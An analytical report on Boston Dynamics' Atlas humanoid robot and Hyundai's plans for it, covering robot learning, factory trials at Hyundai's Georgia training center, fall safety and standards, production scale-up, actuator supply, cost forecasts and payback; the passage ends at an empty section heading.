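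Whole-body movement seems to transfer well from simulation to the real robot. RAI Institute's *Reinforcement Learning Accelerates Humanoid Behavior Production* (2025) reported that an earlier version of Atlas trained on about 150 million simulator runs for each maneuver and could then perform it in the real world with no further training. In November 2026 Boston Dynamics put Atlas on wheels and released a video of it jumping and spinning a full turn, which it did on the first attempt, according to The Korea Times' *Boston Dynamics' Atlas robot pulls off 360-degree spinning jump on wheels* (2026). The company does not plan to sell the wheeled version. The jump is good evidence about the robot's motors and control software, but Atlas may still fumble a plastic clip, because fingers, soft materials and small contacts are harder to simulate.

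### What Google DeepMind and Nvidia add

Atlas's large behavior model learned about objects mostly from robot demonstrations, which are slow and expensive to collect. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models start with knowledge from images and text. A robot that uses one might recognize a part from its name or follow an instruction worded differently from those in its demonstrations.

The second generation of Gemini Robotics came out on July 30, 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes three models. The main one is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and written or spoken instructions into movement. A smaller version runs on the robot itself, so it works without a network connection. The third, Gemini Robotics ER 2, plans jobs that take several minutes, passes each step to the movement model and checks whether the step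 succeeded. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) also emphasizes that this model can coordinate several robots.

In the Spot workshop demonstration, the policy needed a new instruction to begin each stage. With the planning model, Atlas could recognize that the cart was empty and turn to the next bin without being told. The planner can also request human help when uncertain and stop the robot when somebody comes too close.

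Parada reported that the smaller model can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. That would be very useful to Boston Dynamics, which is still changing Atlas's hands. But the humanoid in DeepMind's demonstrations was not Atlas but Apollo 2, made by the American company Apptronik. DeepMind mentioned Boston Dynamics only when thanking its partners. It also acknowledged that its robots still need to move faster, a serious weakness on a production line. On November 10, DeepMind announced a newer model with better dexterity, reliability and safety (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026).

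The partnership with DeepMind gives Atlas access to some of the best robot models available, but probably gives Boston Dynamics no exclusive advantage, because Apptronik already uses the same family of models. If DeepMind supplies similar models to several robot makers, Boston Dynamics will have to compete on its hardware, its control software and the data it collects in Hyundai's factories.

Nvidia, the American chip company, contributes to both running and training the robot. The production Atlas carries Nvidia chips, according to The Decoder's *Boston Dynamics unveils production Atlas designed for warehouses and factory floors*. Onboard computing power matters because a robot that needs a new prediction every 0.8 seconds has little time to get one from a distant data center. Nvidia also leads the market for the graphics chips that run many simulations in parallel, and it offers its own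 software for training robots in simulation. Faster simulation lets a team try more variations in a day, but it does not make the simulated parts behave more like real ones.

Nvidia and Hyundai expanded their alliance in June 2026. After talks in Seoul, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the two companies were "very very close" to industrializing robotics (Constantin, *Nvidia and Hyundai deepen their robotics push around Atlas*, 2026). Nvidia sells the chips for such robots, so his statement is weak evidence about when the robots will be ready.

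### Copying a skill to every Atlas

When Boston Dynamics launched the production version of Atlas, it said that once one robot learns a task, the task can "immediately be replicated across the entire fleet". This is one of the main commercial arguments for the robot because, if the claim is right, a company would have to train only one Atlas for each task, whereas it has to train every new worker.

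The claim is true of the software. A network with 450 million parameters takes up about 0.9 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a factory could send it to hundreds of robots within minutes or hours. The robots are also more alike than human workers. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the robots' simple, symmetrical design lets engineers model them very accurately, which should mean that a policy that works on one robot also works on another.

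But a copied policy will work equally well on a second robot only if the conditions are much the same. A robot at another station may have different lighting, a shelf at another height or a camera slightly out of position. The Toyota team tested this by moving policies to robot stations that had supplied none of the fine-tuning data for the task. This and other changes in conditions lowered the success rate on most tasks. Policies that were pretrained and then fine-tuned coped better than those trained from scratch, but pretraining did not remove the problem.

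Changes to the robot's hardware could also be a problem. The research model that sorted roof racks in Georgia in October 2025 was 15 cm shorter than the production Atlas and had fewer degrees of freedom. In May 2026 Boston Dynamics was experimenting with new hands more dexterous than the ones that lifted the refrigerator. Demonstrations from older bodies can still help. The company has successfully pooled data from the full Atlas and the upper-body test stand, but those two have identical arms and hands. A policy that learned to grip with one kind of hand will probably need new examples for another.

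Copying a policy to other robots also copies its mistakes. Human workers may not all misjudge the same part, but a thousand robots with the same policy could all drop it in the same way. A careful manufacturer would try each new policy on a few robots first, so copying would take longer than the announcement suggests.

Boston Dynamics manages its robots with software called Orbit. It connects them to a plant's own systems, such as the one that tracks which car is coming down the line, and shows managers how well the robots are working. Parts sequencing requires this connection because the robot needs data on which parts go into the next cars. Companies that already use Spot can add Atlas to the same system. Orbit also collects performance figures from the whole fleet, so it could help detect a station where a copied skill works badly. The announcement and the specification sheet do not include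 results from copying a skill to many robots. Boston Dynamics was making only about four Atlas robots a month in early 2026, so it had few on which to test this.

### A known part in a new rack

Suppose Atlas already moves plastic engine covers from a supplier's rack to a cart for the assembly line, and the supplier starts delivering the same covers in a deeper rack with metal dividers. A human worker would probably adjust in a few seconds, but Atlas might need retraining, which could add costs.

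The first change is easy for Atlas. Somebody enters the new location in the plant's system, and Orbit passes it on. The engineers then try the existing policy, which may work if the training included many kinds of racks. But the dividers could hide part of the cover from the cameras, or the robot's arm could hit the metal when it reaches in the usual way. Because the rack is deeper, Atlas might also have to lean or step forward in a way that no operator has demonstrated at this station.

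If the policy fails, an operator has to record new demonstrations. Boston Dynamics has not given a typical number, but 200 is a reasonable guess, given DeepMind's figure for adapting its model to a new robot. At two minutes each, including the time to put the cover back, they would take nearly seven hours, during which the operator, robot and rack would be unavailable for productive work. The engineers then retrain the network and check that it can still handle the old racks, since new training can damage old skills, as it did with Alexa.

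According to the sales material, customers can adapt Atlas to their application "in less than a day". Rodriguez and colleagues were more cautious in May 2026, writing that training and deploying a new behavior in as little as a day was a goal and that the refrigerator lift had taken longer. The lift was an entirely new movement, and a new rack should be easier. With good tools, it seems plausible to do the demonstrations and retraining in a day.

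Proving that the new policy is reliable could take much longer. If a robot makes 50 picks without a failure, a tester can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate is below about 6 percent. Showing a rate below 1 percent takes about 300 picks in a row without a failure, or 100 minutes at one pick every 20 seconds. A rate of 0.01 percent would still mean thousands of failures per shift across 25,000 robots, and showing that the rate is below that takes about 30,000 picks in a row without a failure. One robot would need a week of nonstop work to make that many picks. Ten robots could do it in about 17 hours, but only if their racks and stations were similar enough to combine the results.

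The same condition determines how much Hyundai can save by copying skills. One round of demonstrations and tests costs little per robot if a hundred robots use the new rack, but Hyundai might have to pay for many rounds if a hundred stations each have their own rack. Better foundation models should reduce the number of demonstrations in each round, and Toyota Research Institute expects large behavior models to need fewer as they improve. Hyundai could also make its racks more uniform, since it controls the plants and has great influence over its suppliers. But each rack it redesigns for Atlas weakens the case for a humanoid, which is supposed to fit into existing workplaces.

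## Hyundai's training center in Georgia and the first factory trials

Atlas is learning car-plant work at the RMAC, Hyundai's training center on the grounds of the Metaplant, its car factory near Savannah, Georgia. The center began pilot operation in June 2026 and full operation on September 22, two weeks before Prasad's appointment, as Lee (2026) reported in *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US*. It replicates a production area, with car bodies, parts shelves and workbenches, so Atlas can make its early mistakes without stopping a real line.

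On September 30, Boston Dynamics released a documentary, made with Hyundai and Bloomberg Media Studios, that shows the inside of the RMAC. The Korea Daily's *Atlas Humanoid Robot* (2026) describes scenes in which Atlas bends down in front of a car and lifts a wheel with both arms, moves parts from a workbench, and works around a vehicle alongside another Atlas. Researchers stand next to it and watch their monitors. The robot's maker and its owner produced the film, so they presumably chose the best takes. IT之家's *现代汽车计划部署2.5万台波士顿动力Atlas机器人，并建设年产能3万台的美国工厂* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, reports that trainers at the RMAC also control Atlas by teleoperation, so viewers cannot be sure whether a person was guiding the lift.

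Neither company appears to have published how many robots the center has. At the early rate of four robots a month, Boston Dynamics would have built about 36 by the end of September, and these would be split among the RMAC, Google DeepMind and its own engineers. Output probably rose during the year, but the RMAC is still more likely to have dozens of robots than hundreds.

The center is due to move in 2027 to a new building on the same campus that is about ten times as large. The extra room could hold many versions of the same workstation, which would help because a policy that works at one station may fail at another.

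*Robots are everywhere in Hyundai's Georgia plant, but they can't do everything* (Hansen, 2026) reports that many production steps at the plant next door happen without a person in sight, although people still fill crucial roles. Conventional machines therefore already do many of the jobs that suit them, and Atlas would have to do some of the remaining work. But a new and heavily automated plant probably has better data on its parts and vehicles than an older one, which should make it one of the easier places to introduce a humanoid.

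Atlas had already worked there once, in October 2025, when the research model sorted roof racks for the assembly line without a person controlling it, The Decoder reported, citing a CBS News broadcast. Boston Dynamics invited the CBS program *60 Minutes* to watch and called the event Atlas's "first deployment". The company later described it in its product announcement as "a completed deployment". The job was over by the end of the year, so it was a trial rather than the regular work that "deployment" usually means.

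### How parts sequencing works

Lee reported that Atlas is training at the RMAC to sequence parts and prepare materials for logistics. Parts sequencing is needed because a modern line builds different versions of a car one after another. A supplier might deliver one rack of silver roof rails and another of black ones, while the next three cars need silver, black and silver. Somebody has to pick the rails and arrange them on a cart in that order.

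A robot first needs the order of the cars on the line. Orbit can supply it, but the order can change at short notice, for example when a car leaves the line for a paint repair. A robot working from an old list will fill the cart with parts for the wrong cars.

Next, the robot has to find the right part. Silver and black rails are easy to tell apart, but left and right rails may be near mirror images, and two versions of a part may differ only in a small bracket. The robot then has to grip the rail securely without scratching the paint and lift it out without hitting the next one.

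The slot on the cart can be a loose fit, so placing the part does not require great precision, but the robot must choose the correct slot. If it skips a car on the list and fills the remaining slots in order, every car from that point on will get the part meant for the one behind it. A camera check after each placement could catch the error before the cart leaves.

The robot also has to keep up with the line. If a plant builds one car a minute and each car needs two rails, the robot has 30 seconds per rail, including the walk between rack and cart. It can fill a few carts ahead of time so that a delay of a few minutes does not stop the line.

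Finally, Atlas has to recover from its mistakes. When it drops a rail, it must notice, leave the rail if it is damaged, fetch another and remember which slot is still empty. A person does this almost without thinking, but Atlas may have to learn each response separately.

Assembly is harder than sequencing. The robot often has to position a part within about a millimeter and push or turn it with the right force, and the car may be moving. There is no stock of finished work to keep the line running if the robot is delayed. Mistakes may also end up inside a finished car, whereas sequencing errors can be corrected at the cart. Safety is simpler in sequencing too, because it can be done in a separate area with few people around.

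Hyundai Motor Group gave another reason in its January 2026 strategy, saying it would start with processes that had "proven safety and quality benefits", such as parts sequencing. At the time, the roof racks were Atlas's only publicly known factory job, so "proven" was premature if it referred to Atlas. It may have referred to automated sequencing in general.

Even if Atlas succeeds at sequencing, it would remain unclear whether the job needs legs. The floor is flat and the racks stand in known places, so a two-armed robot on a wheeled base might do the job equally well, with no risk of losing its balance. Work inside a car body, or in an older plant with steps and narrow gaps, would better test the humanoid form.

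### What would show that Atlas is ready

A plant manager could judge the robot mostly by four measures. Parts per hour shows whether the robot can keep pace. The error rate is the share of parts it drops, damages or puts in the wrong slot. Human interventions are the times a worker has to step in, and uptime is the share of scheduled hours in which the robot is able to work.

Any one of these measures can mislead on its own. Suppose a robot handles 120 parts an hour, or 960 in an eight-hour shift, and needs help once every 50 parts, which is about 19 times a shift. If each intervention takes three minutes, a worker spends nearly an hour per shift on that robot and could look after eight robots at most. If the robot needs help once every ten parts, the worker spends almost five hours on it, and Hyundai saves very little labor even though the robot is just as fast.

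Uptime has a similar effect. At 95 percent, a robot is out of service for 24 minutes of a shift. One long breakdown would use up the stock of full carts and stop the line, but many short ones might not.

Hyundai and Boston Dynamics do not appear to have published any of these four figures for Atlas, either from the roof-rack trial or from the RMAC. The company says that "application readiness" was its main measure of progress before that trial, so it presumably keeps such figures. There are innocent reasons to withhold them, since early results would look poor next to those of an experienced worker and competitors would like to see them. Without them, however, outsiders cannot tell how close Atlas is to regular work.

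China's first six national standards for humanoid robots take effect on April 1, 2027. They call for a robot to grasp rigid objects with one arm at least 90 percent of the time, and soft or fragile ones at least 85 percent of the time, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). An official at one of the bodies that drafted the standards described these figures as minimums. They are far too low for a car plant. A robot that handled 960 parts a shift and failed to grasp 10 percent of them would fail 96 times.

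### The schedule to 2030

Hyundai plans to have Atlas start sequencing parts at the Metaplant in 2028 and move on to assembling components by 2030. It also wants to bring Atlas to Kia's plant in Georgia in the second half of 2029, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor Group to Deploy 25,000 "Robot Employees" at Auto Plants*. 권 (2026) reports in *공급망 구축부터 고난도 작업까지···2030 아틀라스 청사진 나왔다* that the group plans to have the robot's main components ready for mass production in 2027.

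| Date | Step | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Research model sorts roof racks at the Metaplant | Done |
| June 2026 | RMAC begins pilot operation | Done |
| September 2026 | RMAC begins full operation | Done |
| 2027 | RMAC moves to a larger building; main components ready for mass production | Planned |
| 2028 | Parts sequencing at the Metaplant | Planned |
| Second half of 2029 | Atlas starts at Kia's Georgia plant | Planned |
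| 2030 | Component assembly | Planned |

The dates for sequencing and assembly did not change between January and October 2026. This is only mildly encouraging, because the steps due so far were a trial and the opening of a training center. The plan does not require Atlas to do a job every day until 2028.

Hyundai also says that it will expand "through process-by-process validation", so it can delay a step if the robot is not good enough. This is sensible for a carmaker, since a stopped line is expensive, but it means the dates are targets more than commitments. The group's plan for 25,000 robots depends on the later steps, because two American plants could use only a small fraction of that number for one kind of job.

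The move to assembly looks like the most optimistic step, because it leaves about two years between Atlas's first regular work and a much harder job. The RMAC could begin training for assembly before 2028, and better foundation models might shorten that training. After assembly, the company wants Atlas to take on more jobs with heavy components and repetitive movements. Some of these may be easier than assembly, because Atlas is already strong and heavy parts do not always need delicate handling.

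### A chip factory and other possible customers

On November 17, 2026, Boston Dynamics announced the first test of Atlas outside the car industry. The customer is GlobalFoundries, an American company that makes chips designed by other firms. Testing will begin at the company's main sites in early 2027, according to The Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2026). The article's text makes clear that Atlas has not yet been deployed there and that testing has not begun, although the headline uses the word "deployed" and a photo caption uses "underway".

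The companies have not disclosed Atlas's tasks or the number of robots, according to IT之家's *波士顿动力人形机器人首次进入半导体制造领域，Atlas明年在格罗方德工厂测试* (2026). Коммерсантъ's *Человекоподобных роботов Atlas впервые испытают на заводах по выпуску чипов* (2026) reports that engineers will first work out which operations a humanoid could do and what the factory would have to change for it, then start training Atlas for some of those operations. Hyundai is further along at the Metaplant, where it has already picked the first job.

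A chip factory is a difficult place for a large walking machine. The Korean news site iNews24's *자동차 공장 밖으로 나온 아틀라스* (2026) mentions strict cleanliness and safety rules and densely packed equipment and pipes, and expects the main test to be whether Atlas can move and work there reliably. A fall could hurt someone or damage very expensive equipment. GlobalFoundries might therefore start Atlas in the subfab, the service area below the production floor, which holds pumps and other support equipment.

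Spot already works in factories. GlobalFoundries has used it in Vermont for more than four years to read gauges and check machines for overheating. Since April 2026, two Spots at its Singapore plant have covered about 900 km and made more than 90,000 inspections, with a mission success rate of 99 percent. Boston Dynamics has not published comparable figures for Atlas. Spot's record makes the supplier more credible, but it is weak evidence of Atlas's chances, because Spot mostly looks at equipment while Atlas would have to handle it.

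GlobalFoundries is an independent customer, so its interest is better evidence of outside demand than the commitments for 2026, but the announcement covers tests, not a large order. Boston Dynamics is also talking to companies in aerospace, food and beverages, logistics and life sciences, where customers already use Spot or Stretch. These customers know the company and its service staff, which should make a trial easier to arrange. However, talks require little from them, and many may not lead to trials or orders.

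### The danger of a fall

If Atlas suddenly loses power, it will probably fall, and a robot of its height falls fast. If a rigid pole of length L tips over from its foot, its top hits the floor at a speed of

v = √(3gL)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². For Atlas's height of 1.9 m, this gives about 7.5 m/s, or 27 km/h. A robot with bending joints would fall differently, and a person standing nearby would be hit before it reached full speed. But even a slower fall could injure somebody badly, especially if the robot was carrying a 30 kg part.

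One solution is to keep the power on until the robot has reached a stable position. In September 2026, Agility Robotics, an American competitor, unveiled a humanoid designed to work close to people (Claims Journal, *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, 2026). The robot, Digit 5, drops to its knees when a person comes around the corner (Tangermann, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, 2026), which leaves it much less far to fall. Kneeling does not help if the power fails while the robot is still standing, so the designers also need backup power or joints that give way slowly.

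Kneeling also takes time. Suppose a robot needs two seconds to get down and a worker walks toward it at 1.5 m/s. The worker covers 3 m in that time, and a falling robot could reach nearly 2 m, so the robot has to start kneeling when the worker is about 5 m away. In a busy aisle, somebody would come that close every few minutes, and the robot would spend much of its shift kneeling.

Atlas's "fenceless guarding" also depends on detecting people. Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion Setting the Standard for Humanoid Robots* explains that any rule based purely on distance is weak because a humanoid is useful for touching things. Hyundai can avoid this problem in sequencing, where the robot touches racks and parts while people stay out of its area. Avoiding it will be much harder in assembly if Atlas has to work next to people on the same car.

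Tech Briefs reports that existing standards, including ISO 10218 for industrial robots, do not cover the safety of humanoid robots. ISO, the international standards body, is drafting a standard for industrial mobile robots, but it excludes robots that have to balance. Its revised standard for service robots does not apply to industrial work.

A separate standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill the gap. It covers legged and wheeled industrial robots that need active control to balance and, in ISO's words, "could become unstable in the absence of power". In June 2026 it was still a committee draft, under review by the experts responsible for it. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a parts supplier that is helping to draft the standard. If that timetable holds, the standard would be published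 around July 2028, after a wider vote and final approval.

Hyundai wants Atlas at work in the Metaplant that same year, so the first robots could start before the standard is ready, or with designs that Boston Dynamics completed before the final text. ISO will separately develop a second part on how to install such robots safely in a particular workplace, and this part matters at least as much to a car plant.

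ISO standards are voluntary, so the lack of one does not stop Hyundai from using Atlas. But the group would have to judge the risks without an agreed benchmark, and workers would have less to check its judgment against. Boston Dynamics will know in advance what the standard will require, because its employee Federico Vicentini helps lead the American delegation working on it. Agility's Kevin Reese is the project leader for the standard. Both understand these machines better than most regulators could, but their employers would benefit from requirements that their robots can easily meet.

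The new Chinese standards suggest a top speed of 0.5 m/s near people, half the minimum walking speed they set for an unloaded robot on level ground. If a robot walks 10 m between rack and cart, slowing from 1 m/s to 0.5 m/s adds ten seconds to the trip, a third of the 30 seconds it has for each rail in the example above. Hyundai could keep people farther away, move the racks closer to the carts or use more robots, but each would require floor space or money.

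## The plan to build 30,000 robots a year

Before Hyundai Motor Group had shown the production version of Atlas, it announced an American factory that would build 30,000 robots a year. In August 2025 it raised its planned US investment from $21 billion to $26 billion over four years. The Asia Business Daily reported that the main addition was this factory, which would build Atlas, Spot and other robots, probably with money from outside partners.

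In January 2026, Hyundai Motor Group added a date, writing in its strategy announcement that by 2028 it aimed to have a production system "capable of manufacturing 30,000 robot units annually". The target covers robots of all kinds and is for capacity, so the group could meet it without building 30,000 robots in 2028.

In slides presented to investors in Boston on May 18, Hyundai Motor Group (2026) described a "Mass Production Facility for Diverse Robots" that would open in 2028 with an initial capacity of 30,000 robots a year. Another slide listed "25,000+ units of captive demand", meaning robots that the group's own plants would use for parts sequencing and assembly. The slide gave no date for this demand.

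In April, Euisun Chung, the group's executive chair, had given a later date, saying that the group aimed to produce up to 30,000 Atlas robots a year by 2030, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Euisun Chung*. The dates are compatible if the factory opens in 2028 and takes two years to reach full output, which would be quick for a new product.

### Yearly capacity and total demand

At its full rate of 30,000 robots a year, the factory could build the Hyundai group's 25,000 in ten months and would then need other buyers. Several press reports instead treated the 30,000 as a total. The Investor, a Korean business site, calculated that Hyundai and Kia would take 83 percent of the robots, and Pearl concluded that 5,000 would be left to sell.

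Reports also differ on where the robots will work. The summary of Carscoops' *Hyundai Now Fully Owns The Robot Maker* put as many as 25,000 in American plants. Lee reported in September that the robots were for Hyundai and Kia production lines around the world "over the next few years", which fits the investor slides better. Only the factory that builds the robots has to be in the United States.

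In October, Amanda McMaster, by then finance chief again, told Fortune that Hyundai had committed to a much higher number, about 50,000 robot deployments at Hyundai and Kia sites, Estrada reported. The group may have doubled its plan since May, or she may have included Spot and other robots. The figure deserves some weight because she spoke on the record, but the report gives no date, price or order.

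The Korean Car Blog's *Hyundai vs. Tesla* gave a higher target of 150,000 Atlas robots a year by 2029. The group's investor slides, published a month later, contain no figure close to that.

Even if the group needed 50,000 robots, the factory could build them in less than two years at full capacity. If each robot lasted five years, the group would then need about 10,000 replacements a year, a third of the planned capacity. With 25,000 robots, it would need 5,000. The factory therefore depends on outside customers, or on large sales of other robots, from about its second full year.

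### From four a month to one a day

A factory that builds 30,000 robots a year would average 2,500 a month, 625 times the four a month that Jones reported for early 2026.

Output seems to have grown since then. VnExpress' *Bên trong nhà máy sản xuất robot hình người của Boston Dynamics* (2026) relays a report on a video that the company released on October 14. The company said it could now make one robot a day in Waltham and wanted to cut the time per robot to about an hour in 2027. These figures describe capacity, and the company did not say how many robots it had finished.

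| Rate | Robots a year | Increase still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Four a month (early 2026) | 48 | 625 times |
| One every working day (October 2026) | About 250 | 120 times |
| One an hour, one shift (goal for 2027) | About 2,000 | 15 times |
| One an hour, day and night | 8,760 | 3.4 times |

If Boston Dynamics reaches its 2027 goal, the last step up in production will be much smaller than the 625-fold increase suggests. To build 30,000 robots a year, a factory working two shifts, or about 4,000 hours a year, would have to finish one every eight minutes. That is a modest pace for a carmaker, since a large car plant finishes a car about every minute. Hyundai knows how to run a line at that speed, but it has never had to find parts for thousands of humanoids or test them all.

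The design is also still changing. VnExpress describes a workshop in Waltham where machinists cut gears and other precise parts next to the engineers who design them. A new part can go into a robot on the same day or the next, which helps Boston Dynamics improve Atlas quickly. In early October, the company introduced a four-fingered hand for the robot. Design changes are more expensive in mass production, because the manufacturer pays for molds, tools and test equipment that suit one design, and every later change makes some of them useless.

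### Where the robots will be built

Boston Dynamics (2026) announced that it would spend $100 million on a large new building in Waltham, with a further $25 million award from the state, and move in from mid-2027. This building is separate from the planned factory for 30,000 robots a year. It will replace three nearby locations and combine manufacturing, research, AI work and staff training for Atlas, Spot and Stretch. The company expects to create 1,250 jobs by 2033 but has not said how many robots it will build there. The timing would suit the goal of one robot an hour, and the mix of uses suggests that the building is meant for development and early production.

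The site of the main factory is less clear. The group's January announcement gives no site, and the May slides give a Georgia address only for the RMAC. Axios' *Hyundai plans 30,000 humanoid robots a year for factories by 2028* (2026) placed the factory at the Metaplant in Georgia, where the first robots are to work.

In late September an official from the carmaker told Lee that the group was still "planning" the factory. The Metaplant produced its first cars about two years after groundbreaking. If the robot factory takes as long, construction has to begin by the end of 2026 for it to open by the end of 2028. A smaller plant or an existing building would take less time, so the date is still possible, but the group has little room for delay.

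The group separately plans to invest about 9 trillion won (roughly $6 billion) at Saemangeum, an area of reclaimed land on Korea's west coast, Star News Korea reported in April. The money would fund a robot manufacturing cluster, an AI data center, hydrogen production and solar power, but the report does not give the robots' share. According to the investor slides, the American hub would test robots in real work and lower their cost, while the Korean hub would handle flexible manufacturing and designs for particular uses.

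### Actuators from Hyundai Mobis

Each of the actuators that move Atlas's joints contains an electric motor, gears that turn the motor's fast spin into slower, stronger movement, and sensors and electronics to control it. The gears have to be precise enough for the robot to place a car part and tough enough to survive the shock of every step. McMaster told Fortune that actuators make up roughly 70 percent of the cost of Atlas's parts and materials. The Investor put their share at about 60 percent.

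Hyundai Mobis is to build the actuators in a new American plant from 2028, with a capacity of more than 350,000 a year. The choice makes sense because Mobis already makes electric power steering, which also combines a motor, gears, sensors and electronics. Financial News (2026) reported in September that construction was scheduled but had not begun.

The plant's capacity looks small for 30,000 Atlas robots a year. It would provide just under 12 actuators per robot. Industry officials told The Investor that each Atlas would need "more than 10", but Atlas has 56 degrees of freedom. If each needs its own actuator, the plant could supply only 6,250 robots a year. The small motors in the hands may come from elsewhere, but a humanoid with six powered joints in each leg and seven in each arm would still need 26 actuators, which would limit the plant to about 13,500 robots a year. Either Mobis will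 have to expand the plant or buy some actuators from other suppliers, or the group does not expect to build 30,000 Atlas robots a year at first. The last possibility would fit a factory for "diverse robots".

According to McMaster, Mobis will supply the actuators at cost. This makes Atlas cheaper for Boston Dynamics, but it means Mobis's shareholders will pay for a factory that earns them nothing. But Financial News reported that analysts at LS Securities, a Korean broker, expected robots to benefit Mobis's earnings sooner than those of other companies in the group, with the first revenue possible in 2027. Sales at cost add to revenue but not to profit, so the arrangement may be temporary, or the analysts may not have known of it.

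Other group companies have smaller roles. Hyundai Glovis will move parts and finished robots, and Hyundai Motor and Kia will contribute production data and experience controlling factory processes. 권 reported in October that the group was also lining up Korean suppliers. Atlas needs cameras, computers and batteries as well as actuators, and a shortage of any of them could halt production.

### The cost forecast and the experience curve

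The best-known forecast puts the cost of an Atlas at $130,000 to $140,000 early in mass production and about $30,000 once the company has built more than 50,000. The Investor attributes it only to "industry estimates", and neither Hyundai nor Boston Dynamics has published a cost or a price. Today's robots, which a workshop makes at a rate of a handful a month, probably cost more than the early estimate. Notebookcheck, a technology site, treated $130,000 as a level that costs had not yet fallen to.

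Economists and engineers use the experience curve to judge forecasts like this. It assumes that the cost of a product falls by the same percentage each time the total number built doubles:

C(n) = C(n₀) · (n/n₀)^(−b)

C(n) is the cost of the nth robot, n₀ is the number of a robot whose cost is known, and b determines how fast the cost falls. Each doubling of n multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so if b is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by about 20 percent.

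The forecast requires the cost per robot to fall from about $135,000 to $30,000, a factor of 4.5. It does not specify which robot costs $135,000, and the required rate of decline depends on that. If it is the 100th, output has to double about nine times before the 50,000th, and the cost has to fall 15 percent with each doubling. If it is the 1,000th, output doubles fewer than six times, and the cost has to fall 23 percent with each doubling. If it is the 10,000th, the cost has to fall 48 percent with each doubling, which is hardly believable.

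The American engineer Theodore Wright found in 1936 that the labor needed to build an airplane fell by about 20 percent each time total production doubled. Solar panel prices have fallen at a similar rate for decades, and the price of Ford's Model T fell by about 15 percent per doubling. The table applies such rates to Atlas.

| Fall in cost per doubling | 50,000th robot, if the 100th costs $135,000 | 50,000th robot, if the 1,000th costs $135,000 |
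|---|---|---|
| 10% | $52,000 | $74,000 |
| 15% | $31,000 | $54,000 |
| 20% | $18,000 | $38,000 |
| 25% | $10,000 | $27,000 |

The forecast is therefore possible but optimistic, because "early in mass production" probably refers to something closer to the 1,000th robot than the 100th. The Korean Car Blog also gives a cost of about $20,000 at 150,000 units. If the 150,000 is also a running total, the cost would have to fall about 23 percent per doubling between 50,000 and 150,000 robots. The whole forecast would then fit a single curve on which roughly the 850th robot costs $135,000, so it may come from such a formula rather than from a study of the parts.

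The cost of parts makes the $30,000 forecast look difficult to meet. Notebookcheck reported that Hyundai wants to cut the price of actuators and joint gears by 70 percent by 2030. If parts account for nearly all of the $135,000, and actuators for 70 percent of the cost of parts, that cut would bring the robot down to about $69,000, close to the $70,000 that Edaily reported in June from an analysis of Atlas's components. The cameras, computers, batteries, hands and frame would still cost about $40,000, so they would also have to become much cheaper for the robot to reach $30,000.

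The revenue estimate from LS Securities gives a similar result. The broker expects Mobis to sell at least about a trillion won of actuators a year if annual Atlas production reaches 30,000. That is roughly $22,000 per robot at the June exchange rate, which implies that the parts for each robot cost $31,000 to $37,000 in total, before assembly and testing.

However, humanoid prices in general have fallen faster than expected. Daum's *AI gets physical* cites a Goldman Sachs finding that the price of lower-end models fell from $50,000 to $30,000 in a year, although the bank had forecast a drop of 15 to 20 percent. Those robots are much simpler than Atlas, but their makers buy many of the same kinds of parts, so a larger market for motors, gears and sensors should also help Boston Dynamics.

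For Hyundai, the average cost matters more than the cost of the 50,000th robot. If costs follow the curve from $135,000 for the 1,000th robot to $30,000 for the 50,000th, the first 25,000 would cost about $1.6 billion, or $64,000 each. McMaster said that Hyundai's commitment gives her company "cost target certainty", but it would be more exact to say that it gives the company volume. The group pays for the expensive early robots in the hope that later ones will be cheap.

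### The two-year payback

Carscoops reported in July that Atlas costs $130,000 and that Hyundai believes the robot will pay for itself within two years. The source of the payback claim is unclear. The May slides include the phrase "2 year ROI payback" (ROI is return on investment), but it appears among slides about the company's more than 500 existing customers, including chipmakers that use robots for inspection, so it seems to describe Spot. Spot costs $100,000 to $300,000 and saves money mainly by finding faults before a machine breaks down, whereas Atlas would have to earn back its cost by handling parts.

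To pay back $130,000 in two years, a robot has to save $65,000 a year. That is about $16 an hour if it works two shifts (4,000 hours a year), or about $32 an hour if it works one (2,000 hours). Hyundai also has to pay for repairs, electricity and the workers who help when the robot gets stuck.

If labor costs a plant $40 an hour with benefits, upkeep takes 10 percent of the robot's price each year, and one worker supervises eight robots, then upkeep and supervision would cost $33,000 a year per robot on two shifts. To pay for itself in two years, Atlas would have to replace $98,000 of labor a year. Two people, one on each shift, would cost $160,000 a year, so the robot could work at about 60 percent of a person's pace. On a single shift, it would have to work faster than a person to pay for itself in the same time.

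This makes the claim reasonable for a reliable robot in a busy, high-wage plant. But Hyundai has not published Atlas's speed or how often it needs help. The plan for 25,000 robots covers plants worldwide, and the Miami Herald reported that the group wants to extend its factory software to Pune, India. If labor there cost $5 an hour, two shifts of human work would cost $20,000 a year, less than the robot's upkeep and supervision in the example.

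Samsung Securities estimated much lower hourly operating costs, according to Daum, at $3.40 for a $100,000 humanoid and $1.20 for a $30,000 one. Both estimates assume that the robot works 22 hours a day for five years, or about 40,000 hours. The purchase price of the $100,000 robot therefore accounts for about $2.50 of the $3.40, leaving less than a dollar an hour for all other costs. Few factories run 22 hours every day, and no humanoid has yet lasted 40,000 hours in factory work.

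The group also plans to offer its robots by subscription, with maintenance and software updates included. An outside customer could stop paying if the robot did too little, so it would not have to count on a two-year payback. The group would then carry the risk that an Atlas breaks down early or that a better model makes it obsolete.

The savings also depend on what happens to the current workers. McMaster argues that robots add to human labor instead of replacing it, by taking on "dull, dirty, dangerous work". But if Hyundai keeps every worker, it saves no wages, and each Atlas has to earn its $65,000 a year by raising output, reducing injuries or filling jobs that the plant otherwise couldn't. Hyundai's Korean union has objected to the robots because it expects the savings to come from wages.

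## Ownership, losses and the possible stock market listing

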